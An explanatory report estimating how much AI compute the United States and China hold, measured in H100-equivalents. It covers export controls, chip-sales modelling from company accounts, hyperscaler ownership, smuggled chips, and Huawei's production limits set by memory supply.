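# How much AI compute the United States and China have, and how much is left for training

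## What is counted, and in what unit

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic that AI requires. Developers need it to build new models and to run finished ones for users. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted which chips may go to China, so the amount of compute in each country now matters to governments as well as companies. Analysts estimate the totals from company accounts, customs records, court papers and press reports.

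Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ widely. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026), which announces a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published the same month by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts it at more than an eighth. In October 2026, Epoch AI added an estimate based on customs records and production data to its *AI chips* page, which gives the United States 72% of the compute added since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Sources in China sometimes cite much higher shares. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21% and the United States at 46%, but these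 are shares of "global computing capacity", a term that is not specific to AI chips.

Each estimate also has a wide range. ChinaTalk's central figure is 2.8 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip), with 90% confidence that the true number is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. That range is 9% to 24% of the world total of 20 million, which ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI. For the least certain parts of such totals, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they draw a value for each uncertain input from a set range, repeat this many thousands of times, and look at the spread of the results.

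### AI chips and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium. In China, Huawei makes the Ascend line. A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by running text through the model and adjusting them a little each time. Inference means using the finished model to produce an answer.

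Training and inference place different demands on hardware. Training a large model spreads a single calculation over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so developers connect the chips with fast network links into a cluster. Inference consists of many separate requests, each small enough for one server or a few, and its speed often depends on how quickly the chip can read its own memory. A country may therefore have many chips in small, scattered groups that serve users well but are of little help in training a leading model.

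### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips would treat a weak processor and a strong one alike. Analysts therefore convert each type into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can do per second, divides it by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

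"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers used in the calculation. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. If a chip cannot calculate in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

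Two chips matter most for China. The first is the H20, a reduced chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Its rated speed is about 296 trillion operations per second, or 0.15 H100e (296 ÷ 1,979). ChinaTalk estimates from Epoch AI's data that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s. This figure is the midpoint of a model, so its last digits are not meaningful. At the unrounded ratio, the purchases come to 223,658 H100e.

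ChinaTalk counts roughly 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips as 498,971 H100e, or 0.77 each, which implies a rated speed of about 1,520 trillion operations per second per chip. These chips supply more than twice the compute of the H20s, though there are fewer than half as many of them. This conversion is less certain than the H20's because it relies on the chip's specification, and there is little independent evidence of how Huawei's chips and software perform in practice. That is the main reason ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese-made chips is wide, from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e.

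H100e is also a poor guide to how well a chip serves users, as prices suggest. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), or about $80,000 per H100e. In the cases the report covers, actual H100s are valued at about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers had few legal alternatives, which explains part of the premium, but the H20 also has unusually high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference.

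### Which chips the export rules let through

The mix of chips in China largely reflects when US export controls took effect. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, announced rules intended to deny China high-end chips and the equipment and know-how to make them, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The rules restricted finished chips based on both their arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between them. They also required new licences for supplies to Chinese plants that make logic chips of the 16–14-nanometre generation or finer, or the denser kinds of memory, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Huawei's production has had to work around those limits ever since.

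Nvidia responded by selling China two modified chips, the A800 and the H800, which almost exactly matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and the H100 but had slower links between chips. Because H100e measures only arithmetic speed, an H800 counts as a full 1.00 despite its slower links. BIS restricted both chips on 17 October 2023. Nvidia followed them with the H20, which has a much lower arithmetic speed.

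| Nvidia chip | Period of legal sale to China | Estimated chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |

The table shows ChinaTalk's figures, rounded. H20s account for 77% of the chips and 51% of the compute. H800s account for 6% of the chips and 26% of the compute, all from a single year of sales.

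Legal sales of the H20 to China stopped abruptly after the US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the chip there. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April, along with a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that deliveries would resume after an agreement with the Trump administration, according to Caixin Global (2025). The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI notes that sales did not pick up again. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export a stronger chip, the H200.

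From October 2023, a Chinese firm that wanted H100-class chips could no longer buy them openly from Nvidia. It could buy smuggled chips, rent chips in a data centre abroad, or buy Huawei's chips instead. Whether a national total includes those chips depends on what the analyst means by a country "having" compute.

### Located, owned or usable

A national total can cover the chips inside a country's borders, the chips its companies own anywhere, or the chips its companies can use, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's customs-based figures of 72% and 10% are based on location, while its figure of just over 5% is based on ownership. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company (a business that rents out computers over the internet), Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. ChinaTalk's total is based on use and covers the chips in China, legal or smuggled, plus those that Chinese firms can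 access remotely.

ChinaTalk puts Nvidia's B200 chip at about 2.5 times an H100, so a server with eight B200s is worth about 20 H100e. If an American cloud company installs that server in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and leases it to a Chinese developer, it counts toward Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership and China by use.

| What happens to the server | Located in | Owned by a company from | Usable by a Chinese firm |
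|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company in Johor leases it to a Chinese firm | Malaysia | United States | Yes |
| A Chinese firm buys it for its own data centre in Johor | Malaysia | China | Yes |
| A broker buys it in Malaysia and smuggles it into China | China | China, with no official sale to show it | Yes |
| An American cloud company in Virginia leases it to a Chinese firm | United States | United States | Yes |

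US rules generally permitted such leases until 16 November 2026, when BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese firms more than a small cluster's worth of compute (ChinaTalk, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*). The rule as issued does not cover data centres inside the United States, the case in the table's last row.

ChinaTalk's breakdown shows how much of the gap between 5% and an eighth comes from what is counted. Legal purchases from Nvidia and its American rival AMD come to about 460,000 H100e, and Huawei's chips to about 700,000. Together they make up 5.8% of a world total of 20 million, close to Epoch AI's ownership figure, which covers the same three suppliers. Smaller Chinese chip designers, which Epoch AI leaves out, add some 200,000 and bring the share to 6.8%. Smuggled chips add 452,000 and raise it to 9.1%. Compute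 rented abroad adds 1,026,000 and raises it to 14.2%, which accounts for more than half of the increase from 5.8%.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk still disagree about smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100e, about 200,000 more than ChinaTalk's, a difference of one percentage point of the world total. The 9.1% that ChinaTalk's components imply for chips on Chinese soil is close to Epoch AI's 10% by location. This agreement is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because the customs-based figure was published ten months after the end of 2025 and counts only chips from 2022 onwards.

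The American count is less disputed. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Some of that compute is abroad, and foreign customers use some of it. Totals by use can overlap, because an American and a Chinese developer might both be able to rent the same server in Johor. All countries' shares by use therefore need not add up to 100%.

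Compute figures depend as much on their dates as on their definitions. The stock of compute is the total accumulated by a given date, and the flow is what buyers add in a given period. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grows at the same rate, about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold was sold in the past twelve months. When the total grows this fast, a country can buy more chips every year and still lose share. Epoch AI reports that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time.

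### From sale to final training run

A country's developers can train on only part of its total compute. A chip passes through six states on its way to producing a new model: sold, delivered, operational, suited to training, allocated to research and development, and used in a final training run. Only some of the chips in each state reach the next.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) tracks total sales or shipments of the flagship chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. For most of the headline numbers, Epoch AI relies on the revenue that chip vendors record. A vendor records revenue when it hands the hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Stock that Nvidia still holds does not count as sold.

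A chip is delivered when the finished server reaches the company that will run it, and operational when that company has installed it, connected the power and switched it on. Epoch AI says that installation can take weeks or months, in addition to assembly time. Power is part of the reason, since a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. If chips start running three months after the vendor records the sale, about a fifth of the compute sold so far is not yet running, because the total grows 2.5-fold a year. ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that have burned out.

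Deployable compute is compute that is running and available to a country's firms for some kind of AI work. Only part of it is suitable for training a leading model, which takes a large cluster of chips with fast links. In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rented compute made up about a fifth of China's total supply, but a third of the compute that China can use to train the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

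Developers then divide their compute between serving users (inference) and R&D, which covers experiments, generating training data, large training runs, and later refinement of models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, more than Epoch AI attributes to all Chinese owners combined at that date. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. The final training run, the last large run that produces the released model, uses only part of the R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other AI laboratories.

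## Chips sold and who owns them: evidence from company accounts

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, but most are listed companies and must publish what they earn. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the document behind its database of chip sales, uses those earnings to estimate the number of chips sold, then converts that number to H100e. The calculation varies by chip maker because the companies disclose different things. For Huawei, *Methodology* combines other analysts' estimates instead.

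### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's accounts matter most, since its chips made up over 60% of the compute that Epoch AI had counted by early 2026. Every quarter Nvidia reports the revenue of its data-centre division and splits it into "compute" (chips and the servers that hold them) and "networking" (the cables and switches between them). In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the division earned $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was compute. A few per cent of the compute revenue comes from software and cloud services. Epoch AI subtracts that part and divides the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price:

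chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of sales ÷ average price

If hardware made up 97% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the same fiscal year, it brought in $99.2 billion. About 13% of that, or $12.9 billion, came from the H20, Nvidia's reduced chip for China. Nvidia also disclosed $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, its newest generation at the time. Nearly all of the remaining $75.3 billion came from the H100 and its successor, the H200. At Epoch AI's average price of $28,200 for 2024, that revenue corresponds to 2.67 million chips. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's database also add up to 2.67 million for 2024. The inputs aren't precise enough to expect so close a match, because Nvidia's fiscal year runs a month behind the calendar year and the shares are rounded.

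Price is the least certain input. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips sold in 2024 were priced between $25,000 and $32,000, which would give between 2.4 million and 3.0 million chips in the example. The range is wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Most buyers get their servers from other firms, such as Dell and Supermicro, so Nvidia's revenue includes only a little of that premium, but nobody outside the company knows exactly how much.

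In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, for $100 billion, and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, in both cases excluding China. These figures can be used to check Epoch AI's model, which estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two totals differ by only 2%, but the model is about 7% below Huang's figures when measured in H100e, because it counts fewer Blackwell chips and each provides about 2.5 times the compute of an H100.

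The Hopper half of this check is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used the number Huang disclosed to adjust the estimate it is meant to confirm. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 they found a bug that had made their code use higher prices than they intended. Correcting it raised the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so they raised their price assumptions slightly, and the count ended up almost where it had been.

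### Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves

Google did not sell its TPUs to other companies before 2026, so this estimate of its TPU spending starts from its payments to Broadcom, an American company that turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from the manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue for its fiscal year 2025, and its executives put custom processors at roughly 65% of such revenue. That comes to about $13 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. As a cross-check, Google's capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending rose at the same rate from $7–7.5 billion in 2024, it would have reached $12–13 billion.

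Epoch AI estimates the price Google pays for each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of parts and assembly. The seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. At a gross margin of about 60%, Google pays about two and a half times that, and Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000. Two outside estimates are similar, at $12,000 and $13,000, but a third is $8,000.

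The mix of TPU generations affects the estimate of TPU compute even more than the price does. By Epoch AI's median prices and ratings, $1 billion bought about 74,000 H100e of the small fifth-generation TPU or about 226,000 H100e of the sixth generation. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed. This raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36%, although its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

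Estimates like these can change a lot when a company discloses a number, as they did for Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI first estimated the stock of Trainium2, the main model, at about 2.5 million, based mostly on the size of the data centres that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds of an H100e, so the cut removed roughly 740,000 H100e. By ChinaTalk's count, that is more than all the AI compute that foreign companies have legally sold to China.

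### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, estimated the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100e. With data to the end of 2025, the estimate is about 20 million, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were already running.

Most of the 90% intervals for individual chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are wide, extending from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia. The database also mixes different measures. For most makers Epoch tries to count chips delivered, whether or not they are running, but Amazon's word "landed" could mean delivered or running. The total excludes Nvidia's unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

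Growth is better established than the total. The compute of chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 first reached the market in volume, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a pause between product generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is for the total stock rather than quarterly sales, and it includes the surge of 2023.

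Sales estimates for 2026 are still incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with 2 million H100e of compute. That was twice the compute shipped in the second quarter, which implies about 3 million H100e in six months, compared with the almost 4 million that Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue also grew, rising 221% in a year to $16.7 billion in the third fiscal quarter.

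If the world's stock also grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year. This extrapolation may understate the gain in inference capacity. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Assigning the chips to owners

The five largest US builders of data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership database explains how Epoch estimates what each of them bought. Epoch assigns all TPUs up to 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia does not disclose each customer's share of its sales. It does tell investors roughly what proportion of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies, a figure that includes chips they get through server makers.

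The researchers start with analysts' estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, Meta for 9.5%, and Amazon and Google for 7% each. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and these companies presumably buy none of its gaming chips, so dividing by 0.88 gives shares of data-centre revenue of about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

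Few new analyst estimates were available for 2025, so the researchers adjusted the 2024 shares to fit the companies' own statements. For most of the year, Nvidia said that large cloud providers made up about half of its data-centre revenue. That group includes Oracle but not Meta, which does not run a cloud business. The 2024 shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Google added up to only 37%, and Oracle could not plausibly account for the rest alone, so the researchers raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each and gave Oracle 7–8%.

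The researchers estimated Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from Meta's capital spending, the money a company puts into buildings and equipment. If the share had stayed at 11% in 2025, a smaller part of Meta's capital spending would have gone to Nvidia during a year of heavy investment in AI. That seemed unlikely, so they raised the share to about 13%.

The estimates also allow for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers buy half of the chips and pay 5–10% less than other customers, each of their dollars buys 3–6% more chips than the average price implies. Oracle's estimated share of 7–8% means that it bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, its largest project, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 installed, or roughly half of that total. This is plausible for the biggest site of a company with other large customers, but the comparison is too rough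 to distinguish a 7% share from a 5% share.

Two smaller owners, CoreWeave and xAI, publish enough for a more direct estimate. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, reported growing from 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 to 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. Each added chip came with about 1,470 watts of capacity, enough to power the chip and its share of the server. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates from that figure and the higher power needs of newer chips that CoreWeave added about 247,000 chips, bringing its total in operation to about 781,000 H100e. Renting out such a fleet at typical prices would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The estimate for xAI, the AI developer that merged with SpaceX, is based on the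 capacity of its two large data centres around Memphis.

| Owner | Estimated H100e at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | about 14 million | Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates, capital spending, Broadcom's revenue, Amazon's disclosure |
| Google (included above) | about 5 million | Broadcom's revenue for TPUs; a share of Nvidia's sales |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 million | Sales of chips made for China; estimates of Huawei's output |
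| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | Chip counts and power capacity, plus chips awaiting installation |
| xAI | about 550,000 | Data-centre capacity |

The hyperscalers own 14 million H100e, or 71% of the world total, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. They own only about 60% of the compute from Nvidia chips, and most of the difference comes from chips they designed themselves. Google has about a quarter of the world total, mainly because of its TPUs. Its TPU compute alone is estimated at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, and even the low end is more than all Chinese companies own. Epoch AI estimates that each of the top US hyperscalers owns more compute than all Chinese companies combined, excluding smuggled chips.

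About a quarter of Nvidia's compute has no identified owner. Smaller cloud companies probably hold most of it, including many in government-backed projects outside the United States. Epoch AI assumes that the chips smuggled into China came from this unidentified quarter, mostly through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia. Counting those chips as Chinese would raise China's share and shrink the unidentified part, without changing the world total or the hyperscalers' 71%.

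Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes part of the uncertainty about each company to uncertainty about the total number of Nvidia chips, which affects the estimates for every buyer at once. Two companies' ranges can therefore overlap even when one almost certainly owns more than the other.

Assigning TPUs to owners will also get harder from 2026 on, because Broadcom's revenue will no longer reflect Google's purchases alone. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of seventh-generation TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive gave a target of one gigawatt for 2026. Epoch AI calculates that this is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, which is more than Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Broadcom has also begun to ship OpenAI's first custom chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

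Only part of the world's compute goes to the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, probably used slightly under half of Google's chips. Google's other chips served cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. Oracle's cloud customers include ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

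### What foreign companies have sold to China legally

The same accounts give the most reliable part of China's total. ChinaTalk takes its figures for legal foreign sales from Epoch AI's data. Besides the four Nvidia chips, these sales include AMD's MI250X (from the same period as the A100) and MI308X (AMD's counterpart to the H20).

| Chip | H100e sold to China | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
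| Nvidia A100 | 62,363 | An assumed Chinese share of worldwide sales |
| AMD MI250X | 582 | An assumed Chinese share of worldwide sales |
| Nvidia A800 | 38,175 | China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (19%); a price of $10,000–15,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | The same revenue share; a price of $25,000–35,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 223,658 | About 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue; a price of $10,000–15,000 |
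| AMD MI308X | 21,523 | $390 million of sales that AMD disclosed; a price of $12,000 |
| Total | 462,724 | |

The rows add up to ChinaTalk's published total of "over 460,000", of which AMD accounts for less than 5%. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The total excludes pending orders for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200.

ChinaTalk's figure of 32,500 MI308X chips equals $390 million divided by $12,000. Its A800 and H800 counts likewise equal the sums of the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's January 2026 table. For legal sales, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI therefore count as one estimate, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

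Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2024 add up to 963,000 H20s, which roughly matches an estimate by analysts cited by Reuters of about 1 million chips shipped that year for more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's count for China is slightly too high, however, because it ignores as negligible about $500 million of H20s that Nvidia sold to a customer outside China. At the average 2025 price of $11,400 each, that would be about 44,000 chips, or 3% of the total H20 count.

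The A100 row is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought 10–20% of A100s before the export controls of October 2022. Its database counts about 589,000 A100s sold worldwide in the first three quarters of 2022, so China would have bought 59,000 to 118,000 of them. ChinaTalk's figure of 198,000 covers purchases since 2020, so it appears to include sales from before the database begins. Epoch AI's median estimate for official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, about 40,000 less than the total of ChinaTalk's Nvidia rows, and the earlier A100s may explain the difference.

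ChinaTalk attributes most of its range to this uncertainty about the A100, but the A100 row seems too small to explain that. The upper limit is 107,000 H100e above the central estimate. For A100s alone to account for the difference, China would need to have bought nearly three times as many as ChinaTalk estimates. Part of the upper range probably comes from other items, since ChinaTalk also allows for a pending MI308X order from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

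Chip age matters more for this Chinese stock than for the world's. Like ChinaTalk, Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have gone out of use, though it puts a typical lifespan at three to six years. Removing every chip sold in 2022 and 2023, about 1.6 million H100e in its quarterly table, would lower the world total of 20 million by only 8%. But the H20 went on sale in 2024, and China bought 47% of its legal foreign compute before that, including A100s dating back to 2020. Without the chips bought before the H20 went on sale, the legal foreign stock would fall to about 245,000 H100e, more than 90% of it H20s.

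## Chips made in China: evidence from production and memory supply

Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it sells, so analysts cannot work back from its revenue as they do with Nvidia's. Instead, they estimate how many chips Huawei could make from the parts it can obtain.

An AI chip combines one or more processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the dies and feed them data. A factory prints many dies on a round silicon wafer and throws away the defective ones. The share that works is the yield. A packaging plant then joins good dies and memory into one unit, and some units fail at that stage too. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs two dies and eight stacks of 16 gigabytes:

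910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

If memory is the smaller term, extra dies add nothing to output.

Yield falls steeply as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres as an illustration. If 70% of those chips work, then at the same defect density:

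yield = 0.70^(die area ÷ 137)

The formula gives a yield of 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die, 18% for the 910C's dies of about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. A wafer also has room for more of the smaller dies, roughly 143 of the 950's against 80 of the 910C's, so it would produce about 50 good dies instead of 14. Huawei's true yields are not public, but Epoch AI thinks this difference is the likely reason Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950.

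### The existing stock and its foreign parts

ChinaTalk's central estimate for Chinese-made chips is about 904,000 H100e, within a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for half of the chips but 77% of the compute.

| Maker | Chips | H100e | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 55% |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,800 | 22% |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 8% |
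| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 5% |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 3% |
| Kunlunxin (owned by Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 3% |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 | 4% |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,400 | 100% |

The true count of chips is probably somewhat higher, because the figures for some of the smallest makers only go up to about the middle of 2025 and ChinaTalk leaves out a few companies that publish no specifications. But even if the five makers in the last row had sold twice as many chips, the total would rise by only 4%.

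Much of this stock was designed in China but uses foreign-made parts. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of US export controls. The Ascend chips in the table contain about 1.9 million dies, one in each 910B and two in each 910C. The TSMC dies could therefore have supplied all of these chips, with about a third of the dies left over to cover packaging losses. Huawei also used some dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, so part of the TSMC supply was probably still unused at the end of 2025.

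The memory was foreign too. The United States announced limits on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates and 11.4 million in all. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

### Why memory sets the limit

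Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or finer by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and they called these estimates conservative. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for every die.

That figure depends on yield. Five million 910Cs need 10 million good dies. At the illustrative 18% yield, that would take about 59,000 wafers a month, nearly all of SMIC's estimated capacity. At 40% it would take about 26,000, which SMIC could supply if it made fewer phone chips. Patel and colleagues expected yields to improve and Huawei's own factories to add capacity. Even if these estimates are far off, die output would still be far above what the available memory could support.

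They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They forecast that China would have enough dies for 5 million chips but enough domestic memory for at most 300,000. Without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than the 805,000 they counted for 2025.

Huawei appears to have avoided that fall by designing a chip that does not need HBM, although Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei split the work between two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR handles "prefill", the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT has more than twice the memory bandwidth and is meant for training and for "decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer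 and rereads its memory for every token (a word or piece of a word).

Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, an ordinary type of memory that CXMT makes in large amounts. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and a purported photograph shows its memory too far from the dies for HBM. Huawei describes the memory as a form of HBM it designed itself, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a Reuters report. Huawei has not disclosed who makes the memory or how. If the 950PR did need true HBM, CXMT could not have supplied enough for the planned number of chips.

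### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascends, based on a separate supply of memory for each model.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 | 0.77 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
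| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 871,000 |

Epoch AI's published total is 880,000 H100e, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The older 910C counts as more H100e than the newer 950 because its dies are larger. Its rating is also based on its 16-bit speed relative to the H100's, which is 989 trillion operations per second.

Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 910Cs is based on how much stockpiled memory was left. The 13 million stacks held 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this, or 166 million gigabytes, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used this memory in roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. Those chips contain 97 million gigabytes, but if a fifth of packages fail, making them used about 122 million. The remaining memory, about 45 million gigabytes, would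 be enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because HBM smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the memory that would have come from the stockpile.

The estimate of smuggled memory is the weakest input. Analysts suspect that two distributors of Samsung memory supply China, so Epoch AI treats their sales above a normal level as smuggling and converts the dollars to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative". According to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), intermediaries in other countries send partly assembled modules to China, where companies remove the HBM and put it on Chinese chips. This memory might not show up in sales figures at all.

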